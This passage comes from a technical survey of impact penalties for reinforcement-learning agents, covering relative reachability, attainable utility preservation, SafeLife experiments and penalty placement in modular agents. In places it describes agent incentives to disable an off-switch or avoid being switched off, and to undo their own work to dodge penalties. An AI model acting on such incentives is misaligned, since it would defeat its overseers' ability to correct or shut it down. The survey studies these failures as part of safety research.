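Here R_spec is the reward that the designers wrote, which in a decomposed agent would be the sum of the module rewards. The baseline b is the state that we compare with the present state, d measures the deviation between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty on that deviation. The proof that damage to an unowned variable carries no penalty requires that no reward depends on that variable, so it no longer applies once d depends on the whole state.

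The penalty lowers the agent's reward for a change but doesn't forbid it, so the agent can still make changes that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs for an omelette. A rule against all irreversible changes would forbid the omelette. A penalty of the right size outweighs the small gain from knocking over the vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

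### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline for an impact penalty is the starting state. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi test, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nothing can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behaviour known as interference.

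The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can avoid that penalty by collecting its reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

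In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, in the step when it earns the reward, because the intact vase is part of the baseline after that.

Comparing states only one step ahead misses delayed harm. If the household robot unplugs the aquarium heater, the fish are still alive a moment later. The usual remedy is a rollout, in which a model predicts what happens if the agent does nothing further. The agent compares a rollout from the state after its action with one from the baseline. If the rollouts cover enough hours, the fish die only in the first.

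*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a case that rollouts don't solve. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by shutting the door. Likewise, once the robot has been penalized for unplugging the heater, it would have no reason to plug the heater back in. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, which would have kept the fish alive.

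Lindner and colleagues agree that offsetting is sometimes desirable. Shutting the door undoes a step the agent took to complete its task, while returning the vase to the belt undoes the task's purpose. They discuss a proposal to allow all offsetting and protect the purpose by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. They object that such a reward could be large enough for the agent to ignore harm in those states, that it would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion. They suggest using a causal graph to find the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, but they have no version for tasks without a goal state.

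Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car would then incur no penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash too. A household robot can usually stop safely, but Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to choose a safe baseline for continuous control, such as driving.

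### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it is to return to the baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has to break an egg gets no extra penalty for also setting the kitchen on fire.

Their alternative, relative reachability, takes into account how many other states the agent can still reach:

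d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x, and s′ is the baseline. The reachability R(s; x) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from s to x, and 0 if it can't get there. If outcomes are random, R is the expected value of γⁿ under the best policy for reaching x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

An example world has a vase, whole or broken, and a door, open or shut. In one step, the robot can open or shut the door or break the vase, but it can't repair the vase. In the baseline, the vase is whole and the door is open, and γ is 0.9.

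| Reachability from | Whole, open | Whole, shut | Broken, open | Broken, shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, open (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Whole, shut | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Broken, open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Shutting the door reduces the first entry by 0.1 and the third by 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475. Breaking the vase reduces the first by 1 and the second by 0.9, which gives 1.9/4 = 0.475, ten times as much. Without discounting, the penalties are 0 for the door and 0.5 for the vase.

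This is enough to save the vase from the parcel robot, even though no reward mentions vases. The robot's short route scored 6 and its long route 4. Suppose the vase is the only thing in its world that the robot can't restore. With the undiscounted version and a stepwise baseline, breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 0.5λ, so the robot takes the long route once λ is above 4.

The formula also gives less protection as damage accumulates. With several vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, breaking the second removes another quarter, and breaking the third an eighth. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply or teach the weights.

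The undiscounted version does not protect the papers on the desk, because reordering them is reversible. The exact measure is also hard to compute, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. Twenty binary variables already give about a million states and a trillion pairs of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random numbers assigned to states, and the agent learns action values Qᵢ for each. With ∅ for doing nothing, the method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses

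Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is usually Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a constant makes no difference.

The world with the vase and the door shows why random rewards can help. Suppose auxiliary reward A gives 0.3 per step for whole and open, 0.9 for whole and shut, 0.5 for broken and open, and 0.2 for broken and shut. Reward B has the same numbers with "whole" and "broken" swapped. With γ at 0.9, the action values in the starting state are:

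| Action | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.86 | 7.75 |
| Shut the door | 8.40 | 7.97 |
| Break the vase | 4.80 | 8.06 |

Under A, the best plan is to shut the door and leave the vase whole, and breaking the vase rules that out. Under B, the best plan includes breaking the vase, so breaking it now changes the value only slightly. The summed changes in value, divided by the scale, give a penalty of 0.05 for shutting the door and 0.22 for breaking the vase. Reward B alone would give the vase little protection, which is a reason to use several auxiliary rewards.

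AUP also penalises gains in ability, to handle cases like the off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can keep pursuing every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But penalising gains can also hinder useful changes, according to Krakovna and colleagues.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* turns the penalty into a bonus for what the agent could still do afterwards:

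r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and every task has the same probability, F(i). Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to complete task i from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β is the weight.

This version makes the agent interfere with the sushi, because some future tasks involve an uneaten dish. The paper therefore adds a second, imaginary agent that starts from the inaction baseline and needs n′ steps to complete the task. The value becomes the expectation of γ^max(n, n′), so the real agent gets no extra reward for tasks that its inaction would have made impossible.

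In the world with the vase and the door, the average value of the future tasks is 0.9025 if the agent leaves everything alone and 0.4275 if it breaks the vase. The difference is 0.475, the same as the relative reachability penalty. For worlds without randomness, the paper shows that the two methods give the same incentives and proves that the version with a baseline creates no incentive to interfere.

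### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures on the sushi, the vase on the belt and a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. Both moves are irreversible, but pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable. The table shows which combinations led to the desired behaviour.

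| Baseline and measure | Leaves sushi alone | Keeps vase off belt | Keeps box out of corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, relative reachability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction, discounted relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction, relative reachability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

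The researchers chose each penalty's weight based on how well the agent scored on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who hasn't thought of the box doesn't have that measure, so the results show that a suitable weight exists for the successful designs, but not that a designer could find it.

With a perfect model of the world and rollouts of up to nine steps, AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, which included a crate near a corner, a pacing human and an off-switch. A version without a model failed only the off-switch test, because if the agent can still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now changes the auxiliary value by just 1. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a difference of 250. The default was 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough to protect the crate.

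The future-task method passed its sushi, vase and box tests when the agent computed the values exactly, and it caused no side effects in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. Rewarding only the ability to return to the start failed in that puzzle because collecting a coin is irreversible. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus. Here the researchers used the largest bonus weight that still let the agent collect most or all of its task reward, which doesn't require knowing the side effect in advance.

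### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent observes a window of 25 by 25 cells and earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns don't count toward the reward, but the agent can easily destroy them. The side-effect score compares the final positions of the green cells with the positions they would have had without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

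The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. From these observations, a neural network learned to compress the window into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent 1 million steps learning the action values for that reward and 3.9 million steps training on the task with the penalty. The next table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

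| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building cells near random sources of new cells | 39% | 11% higher |

These are substantial reductions for a penalty that was given no information about green cells, though the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its initial value caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but the agent also earned less reward. The agent with that penalty usually earned nothing near the random sources, where much of the change isn't the agent's doing.

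Adding more auxiliary rewards did not help, although it had in the gridworlds. With eight instead of one, the agent's average task reward on the first task fell from 30.9 to 0.2. The researchers had no firm explanation.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty with AUP's form to language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary action values with scores from other models and adjust the weight during use:

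λ ← λ + η (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The test used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for its value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, because the games have no option to do nothing.

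With a target of 10%, the penalty reduced the violation rate in one game from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54 to 49. In another game, it reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

Those five dimensions were chosen in advance, so the games don't test protection for variables nobody listed. The weight adjustment would even reduce protection for such variables. With η and α both at 0.1, every step without an observed violation lowers λ by 0.01. If the agent keeps damaging something that no one checks, the loss stays at zero and the penalty gets weaker. SafeLife is a more informative test for unnamed side effects, even though its agents are much less capable.

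### Refusal to act and the choice of weight

A penalty that covers everything can make an agent do nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, almost any action leads to a very different state than inaction would. A robot that crosses the room might alter next month's weather. The better the agent is at predicting these effects, the larger its penalty for ordinary movements. If the designers lower λ until the agent moves again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm.

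One reply is to describe the world in coarser terms, which leave out most of these differences. Another is to compare probabilities instead of single predicted futures. The chance of rain next month, for example, is about the same whether or not the robot moves. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that compared probabilities in this way when they wrote.

Even without chaos, the useful range of weights can be narrow. In a separate series of SafeLife runs on the first task, the researchers varied AUP's final weight:

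| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

With the impact penalty set to 0.1, the agent avoids about half of the side effects and loses almost no reward. Avoiding most of the rest means losing more than half of the reward, and with the penalty set to 5 the agent no longer moves.

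Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues object that the useful range may be so small that a single step skips it, turning an agent that does nothing into an unsafe one. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight automatically, but their method needs a signal that harm has occurred. They compared it with a fixed weight in a gridworld where the agent can harm eight species, whose numbers rise in summer and fall in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the adjusted weight reduced harm from 88 to 61 in summer but raised it from 19 to 55 in winter, when the agent explored more. Over both seasons, the adjusted weight led to slightly more harm than the fixed one, but the agent spent less time waiting in place.

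Changing the penalty's weight, λ, cannot correct a measure that doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising λ strengthens that preference until the plant shuts down.

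### The variable has to be in the representation

An impact penalty can protect a variable that is missing from every reward, but only if the variable is in the description of the world that the agent uses to compute the penalty. If that description doesn't include the vase, "whole, open" and "broken, open" are the same state. Breaking the vase then causes no deviation, so it adds no penalty, however large λ is.

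By the earlier induction, the penalty can't depend on the vase if the vase influences none of the represented variables. If the vase does influence one of them, it gets some indirect protection. For example, a penalty computed on a description that includes water on the floor would discourage the robot from knocking over a full vase, but not an empty one.

However, nobody has to list the variable by name. A camera image can show a vase that the designers never thought about, and the agent in SafeLife received a grid of cells without being told which colour mattered. But a network can lose an object when it compresses the image. When the SafeLife researchers replaced their trained network with a random compression, AUP prevented few side effects in three of the four tasks. They also note that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its effects far away.

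Using a coarse description of the state to keep the agent from refusing to act is risky. The description is supposed to leave out irrelevant details, such as the exact movement of the air, but someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. A designer who forgot the vase when writing the rewards may forget it again when writing the description.

### From undivided agents to modules

The agents in the gridworld and SafeLife tests each had a single task reward, so none of the experiments combined an impact penalty with reward modules. The penalty definitions should still apply to agents with reward modules, because the baselines and deviation measures depend on how the world works and not on how the designers divided the task. In the world with the vase and the door, for example, breaking the vase has a relative reachability penalty of 0.475 whether the agent has a single reward or several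 modules.

The penalty weights are less likely to carry over. Turner and colleagues show that if the task reward is multiplied by a constant, the penalty weight λ must be multiplied by the same constant to keep the behaviour unchanged. So the designers may have to retune the penalty when someone rescales a reward module or adds another.

A decomposed agent also lacks a ready-made representation for computing the penalty. In the bunny's world, neither module observes the flowers, so a penalty computed on either module's 625 states would be zero for trampling them. The full state has 31,250 values, so exact relative reachability would need nearly a billion pairs, and AUP with five actions would need 156,250 table entries for each auxiliary reward. A table with only the bunny's position and the flowers would need 50 states, but a designer would have to think of the flowers to build it.

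## Where in a decomposed agent should the impact penalty go?

An undivided agent has one reward function, so its designers subtract the impact penalty from that. In a decomposed agent, they can put the penalty in its own module, add a copy to every module's reward, have the arbitrator subtract it, or make it a separate objective that ranks above or below the task. Two published designs each come close to one of these placements, but a comparison of all four has to rely mostly on arithmetic.

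### The vase under each placement

Let p be the total penalty for breaking the vase, which is the penalty weight times the measured deviation. Without the penalty, the scores from the parcel robot's modules sum to 6 for the short route, which breaks the vase, and 4 for the long route.

| Placement | The robot spares the vase if |
|---|---|
| Separate module | p is above 2 |
| Full copy in each of n modules | np is above 2 |
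| Arbitrator, counting only the next action | It can still turn back when it reaches the vase, and p makes that worthwhile |
| Objective below the task | The slack is at least 2 |
| Objective above the task | The impact it may cause is below p |

A separate impact module outputs −p for the short route and 0 for the long one, so the sums become 6 − p and 4. The arithmetic is the same as for a vase module, but the designers don't have to name the vase. They can also change the penalty's weight or the impact measure without changing the other modules.

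If the delivery and energy modules each subtract the full penalty instead, the arbitrator adds up both copies, and the short route's sum falls to 6 − 2p. The robot then takes the detour once p is above 1. With n modules, the penalty has n times its intended weight, so the weight changes whenever someone adds or removes a module. If the designers choose p so that the robot tolerates minor disturbances, such as shifting a few papers, and then add ten modules for other chores, each with its own copy of the penalty, the robot may become too cautious to cross the room. Dividing each copy by n prevents this, but then every module's reward depends on how many other modules there are, and programmers can no longer write the modules separately.

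An arbitrator that adds up the modules' values and subtracts only the penalty for its next action can still choose the route that hits the vase, because the two routes divide well before it. If the robot would hit the vase on its third step, the first step of the short route carries no penalty, and the short route's value of 6 still exceeds the long route's 4. By the time the vase is directly ahead, the robot may be in a passage too narrow to turn around in, and then no value of p helps. To choose well at the fork, the arbitrator has to estimate the penalties of later actions. If it learns that estimate, it is doing what a separate impact module would do.

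Ranking the objectives makes the size of p much less important. If the task comes first, the robot keeps only the routes within the slack. The detour is worse by 2, so a slack of 1.9 rules it out, even if the vase is very valuable. If impact comes first, the robot takes the detour however long it is. This protects the vase, but standing still usually has the lowest impact, so a robot allowed hardly any impact might never set out.

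All of these designs need a component that observes the full state, which requires larger tables. In the bunny's world with flowers, if doing nothing is a fifth action, the two task modules need 6,250 table entries in total. A full-state impact module alone needs 156,250, as many as an undivided agent, so the modular agent needs more entries overall. If both task modules include a copy of the penalty, each needs the full state, for a total of 312,500 entries.

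The impact module also makes learning harder for FindFood, which now experiences unexplained detours around flowers as well as around the wolf.

### Can the existing modules' values serve as the penalty?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing the values of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Using a decomposed agent's existing action values as the auxiliary values would save extra tables and training, but the penalty for breaking the vase would be zero, because no module's values depend on an unowned variable.

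The penalty for moving toward the vase may be nonzero, which could mislead a designer who checks only whether the agent is penalized. With γ at 0.9, the delivery module assigns 6.56 to setting out on the short route, 5.31 to setting out on the long one, and 5.90 to waiting one step and then taking the short route. Before weighting and scaling, its contributions to the penalty are 0.66 for the short route and 0.59 for the long one. Both contributions would be the same in a house without a vase, because they reflect only how much earlier or later the parcel arrives.

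The existing values give influencing variables some protection. Unplugging the aquarium heater raises the charging module's value, and AUP penalises gains as well as losses. But if the robot does nothing now, it can still unplug the heater one step later, so the module's value after unplugging differs from its value after doing nothing only by the effect of a short delay. The penalty is therefore small, and protecting the fish would require a very large penalty weight.

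The penalty can protect the vase only if at least one auxiliary goal depends on the vase, as random rewards over the full state do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent that can build other agents may weaken a penalty that measures only what that agent could do itself. This limit applies wherever the penalty goes.

### Why the impact module should learn on-policy

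A separate impact module with the right weight can still fail if it learns wrongly. Suppose a robot has opened a door and has five steps left to walk. Each step uses 1 unit of energy. The door is shut in the baseline, so each step also adds an impact penalty of 1 while the door is open. The robot can shut the door by remote command, which uses 2 units of energy and requires no walking. There is no discounting.

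Walking on with the door open incurs a penalty of 5 for energy and 5 for impact, a total of 10. Shutting the door first incurs a penalty of 2 + 5 = 7, so the robot should shut it.

Local Q-learning calculates each module's values as if the robot's next action will be the one with the highest value for that module. For the energy module, that action is always walking, so walking has a value of −5 and shutting the door has a value of −7. For the impact module, it is always shutting the door, which has a value of 0. Walking has a value of −1 for the impact module because the calculation counts one step with the door open and then has the robot shut it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

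| Steps left | Walk on (energy + impact) | Shut the door (energy + impact) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 − 1 = −6 | −7 + 0 = −7 |
| 4 | −4 − 1 = −5 | −6 + 0 = −6 |
| 3 | −3 − 1 = −4 | −5 + 0 = −5 |
| 2 | −2 − 1 = −3 | −4 + 0 = −4 |
| 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −3 + 0 = −3 |

Walking on scores 1 higher in every row, so the robot never shuts the door and incurs a penalty of 10. This is the "illusion of control" that Russell and Zimdars described, and here it weakens a safety measure. The impact module registers the open door correctly and has the right weight, but its value for each delay is calculated as if no further delay will follow.

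Sarsa modules evaluate what the arbitrator actually does. As long as the robot keeps walking, the impact module's value for walking with five steps left moves toward −5, and the summed value moves toward −10. Shutting the door has a sum of −7, so the robot shuts it once it has tried doing so often enough while exploring. Walking one step first and then shutting the door would total −8, so waiting is no better. With only one step left, walking has a sum of −2 and shutting the door has a sum of −3, so the robot correctly leaves the door open.

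The example depends on a penalty that recurs for as long as the door is open. With a stepwise baseline, the robot would incur the penalty once for opening the door and gain nothing by shutting it, whichever learning rule the modules used.

Laroche and colleagues examined two other ways of avoiding the illusion, and neither suits an impact module well. One is to keep local Q-learning and lower the discount factor, γ. In Pac-Boy, an agent with γ at 0.9 went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, while an agent with γ at 0.4 played almost optimally. They proved that a low enough γ prevents such standstills in deterministic worlds if every move can be undone and no reward is negative. An impact penalty is a negative reward, so the proof doesn't apply. In the door example, the sum for walking exceeds the sum for shutting the door by γ⁵ when five steps are left, so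 the robot walks on at any positive γ. A low γ would also make the module give almost no weight to the deaths of fish hours after the robot unplugs their heater.

The other way is to have each module assume that future actions will be random, so that it doesn't rely on the agent taking the actions it rates highest. This makes the agent too cautious in dangerous places. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which the agent avoids because a random walk across it would probably end in a fall. An impact module of this kind would overestimate the danger of any room with a vase, and the robot might stop delivering parcels there.

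Designers who have to use local Q-learning could instead put the penalty into the module whose reward falls when the agent avoids the side effect. If the energy module's reward includes the impact penalty, its values reflect both the 2 units of energy used to shut the door and the penalty for leaving it open. Shutting the door now has a value of −7 and shutting it one step later has a value of −8, so the module favors shutting it now. This works because both terms of the trade-off are in one module's reward. But the energy module then needs the full state, and the problem would return with a side effect that reduces another module's reward.

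### Training a safe agent separately

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested a design with a separate component for side effects, though its components don't add up action values. A task agent chooses all the actions and receives only the task reward. A second, "virtual" safe agent receives the same state and learns in its own copies of the environment, with a side-effect measure as its only reward. The safe agent affects the task agent only during training, by changing what the task agent minimises:

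task loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities

The task agent thus learns to earn reward while choosing roughly as the safe agent would, and β sets how strongly the safe agent influences it. Miret and colleagues tried two measures of the distance between the agents. The first, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if the agents choose every action with the same probability and log 2 (about 0.69) if they never choose the same action. The second, a form of the Wasserstein distance, compares summaries of the agents' behaviour.

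The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on how much the agents disagree, and only indirectly on how much damage an action does. If the safe agent has learned never to break vases and never to shift papers, the distance is 0.69 whether the task agent is certain to break a vase or certain to shift papers. If the safe agent finds four actions equally harmless and picks among them at random, the distance is still 0.38 when the task agent is certain to take one of them. The design therefore gives up the graded penalty that relative reachability and AUP provide. A designer could use either measure as the safe agent's reward, since the method works with any measure of side effects, but the task agent would receive the information only through the safe agent's choices.

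Miret and colleagues used SafeLife, the game in which an agent can destroy living patterns while it builds or removes cells. They tested both tasks in still worlds, where patterns change only if the agent interferes, and in dynamic worlds, where patterns also change on their own. The comparison agent used the method from *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, of subtracting the side-effect signal directly from the task reward. The researchers tested the agents every 100,000 steps on 100 levels not used in training.

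| Task | Safe-agent design compared with a direct penalty |
|---|---|
| Removing cells, still world | Slightly more task reward, slightly more side effects |
| Building cells, still world | About the same reward and side effects |
| Removing cells, dynamic world | Solved the task, while the directly penalised agent did very little |
| Building cells, dynamic world | Slightly more task reward when both agents trained together |

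The third result, which looks the most impressive, may be due more to the penalty's weight than to its placement. The direct penalty had a weight of 0.3 in all four tasks, and we would expect an agent to barely act if the weight is too high for its task. Miret and colleagues report that the results depend strongly on both methods' weights, and they chose the settings they judged best. They also picked each agent's best version by its performance on the 100 test levels, so the scores for all methods are probably somewhat too good.

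The more useful finding is that a safe agent trained on one task can be reused for another. In some runs, the researchers kept a trained safe agent fixed while a new task agent learned a different task. For example, a safe agent from the still world, where the task was to remove red cells, guided a task agent that was building cells in a dynamic world. Task agents guided by a reused safe agent did about as well as the directly penalised ones in that dynamic world, and in the other worlds they largely matched task agents that had trained alongside their own safe agent.

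A Sarsa impact module can't offer this, because its values describe the current arbitrator's policy and become outdated when the designers add a task. The safe agent avoids this problem by learning what it would do if it were in control. The same assumption caused the impact module's error with the open door, but it does less harm here because the safe agent passes on a preference for shutting the door, and no values are summed in a way that would understate the penalty for walking. Its preferences may still be unsuitable when they are part of a longer plan that the task agent won't complete.

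The SafeLife experiment supports keeping the side-effect objective separate. However, the safe agent received the same observations as the task agent, so the experiment did not test how such a component works next to task modules with reduced states. SafeLife also supplies the side-effect signal, whereas a household robot's designers would have to supply an impact measure.

### Putting impact first

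When values are summed, a large enough task reward can always outweigh the penalty. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum but changes what the higher-priority modules contribute to it. In each state, a higher-priority module permits only the actions whose values are within a tolerance ε of its best one, much like the slack of the warehouse robots. It contributes 0 for a permitted action and −∞ for a forbidden one, while the lowest-priority module contributes its ordinary values. The arbitrator still adds these up, but no finite reward can offset the −∞ on a forbidden action.

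For the parcel robot, we could rank an impact module first and the combined delivery and energy reward second. If p is above the tolerance, the short route's sum is −∞ and the long route's is 4, so the robot takes the long route. It would still do so if we multiplied the delivery reward by a hundred.

The modules learn in order of priority. The first trains alone, and each later one learns its task using only the actions that the modules above it permit. "Soft" refers to a learning method that favours good actions without settling on a single best one. This helps identify many nearly equivalent actions, which leaves the lower-priority modules more to choose from.

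In the main test, an agent moving in two dimensions had to reach an area at the top, with the way blocked by an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Avoiding the obstacle had priority. When Rietz and colleagues combined two separately trained modules, the agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes drove into the U and got stuck because the goal module had learned its values for an agent that could drive straight up. After further training under the restriction, the agent drove out and around. For this, the researchers needed only the stored data from the earlier training, with the forbidden moves removed, and the agent then did about as well as a path-planning program.

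They also compared six methods that had to learn the second task without getting worse at the first. Only prioritized soft Q-decomposition kept collisions at zero. Some of the others reached the goal sooner by going through the obstacle. Three of the comparisons bear directly on where a penalty should go:

- One agent added up the modules' action values, as in ordinary Q-decomposition.
- One subtracted 100 from the goal reward for every forbidden action instead of ruling the action out.
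- Two used standard learning algorithms with an extra term for the divergence from the policy that avoids obstacles, which is close to Miret and colleagues' design.

None of these stayed free of collisions. The second probably failed in part because an agent has to try a forbidden action to learn that it is penalised, whereas a restriction takes effect from the start. In another test, a simulated robot arm with nine controls had to reach a target without entering a fixed block of space. The prioritised agent moved around the block, while an agent that added up the values moved through it.

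In both worlds, the highest-priority reward named the thing to avoid. Putting a general impact penalty in its place is an extrapolation, and the choice of tolerance becomes harder. On the plane, the researchers tried a range of tolerances with five training runs each:

| Tolerance ε | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Optimal | No progress |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Much better |
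| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Moved through the obstacle | Optimal |

The useful range of tolerances is narrow, as it was for the weight of an impact penalty. The tolerance also applies to each action separately, so small impacts can add up. In the open-door example, an impact module that trains alone values walking at −1 and shutting the door at 0 in every state. A tolerance of 1 permits walking each time, and the robot causes a total impact of 5. A tolerance below 1 makes it shut the door.

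Rietz and colleagues suggest looking at the module's values in important states and setting the tolerance ε to exclude the undesired actions. This is straightforward for an obstacle, but with a vase that nobody has thought of, the designers don't know which state to look at or which action to exclude.

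## Can the agent keep unowned variables fixed unless told otherwise?

Designers can't write a specific rule for a variable they haven't thought of, but they can lock every variable by default until someone clears it for change. Unlike an impact penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh, a lock forbids the agent from breaking a vase however valuable the delivery it is making. The hard part is deciding which changes to permit, because the agent has to change some variables to do its work.

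### Conditions that the agent must not disturb

An early proposal of this kind comes from Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*. They worked on planners, which are programs that choose a whole sequence of actions before taking any. One of their examples is a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90%, and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of constraint:

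- *Dont-disturb(C)* means that no action may make condition C false if it was true at the start.
- *Restore(C)* means that C may be false for a while but has to be true again at the end, unless this conflicts with the goal.

Dont-disturb constraints have priority over the goal, and the goal has priority over restore constraints. The household robot's designers could write a dont-disturb constraint for the fish being alive and a restore constraint for the aquarium heater being plugged in. The robot could then unplug the heater to charge its battery, but it would have to plug the heater back in before the fish died, even if the battery wasn't full.

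Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

1. *Disavow.* The vase was already broken at the start, so the action does no new damage.
2. *Confront.* The action breaks the vase only under some condition, such as when the robot is carrying a ladder. The planner makes sure that the robot puts the ladder down first.
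3. *Evade.* The constraint allows the deletion of files that have a backup, so the planner has the agent copy the file to tape.
4. *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

With restore constraints, by contrast, the planner first plans for the goal alone and then adds steps to clean up, so it may choose a method that leaves a permanent mess even when another method would leave none. Weld and Etzioni did not see this problem in the cases they studied, and they point out that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

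One constraint can cover many objects, such as every file without a backup. But someone has to write it, and if nobody writes one that covers the vase, this planner can break it just as a Q-decomposition agent can.

### Locking whatever nobody has cleared

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) closes this gap by adding a category for variables that nobody has mentioned. The paper's robot sorts the state variables, called features, into three groups. It may change the *free* features, such as its own position, and must never change the *locked* ones. It hasn't been told whether the user minds changes to the *unknown* ones, so it treats them as locked until the user allows it to change them.

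The robot then looks for the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown variable differs from its starting value. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The quantities to choose are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises the total reward,

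Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

under two constraints. The first has to hold for every state s′:

Σ x(s′, a′) = start(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Here start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. This constraint makes the visits to each state match the arrivals there, so x describes a policy the robot could follow. The second constraint sets x(s, a) to 0 in every state where a locked or unknown variable has changed.

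If the vase is unknown, the second constraint excludes the parcel robot's short route, so the robot takes the long one. The designers don't have to tune a weight. The program also rejects plans that cause delayed harm, provided that the model includes that harm. For example, if the fish die hours after the robot unplugs the heater, the program rejects the plan because it leads to a forbidden state.

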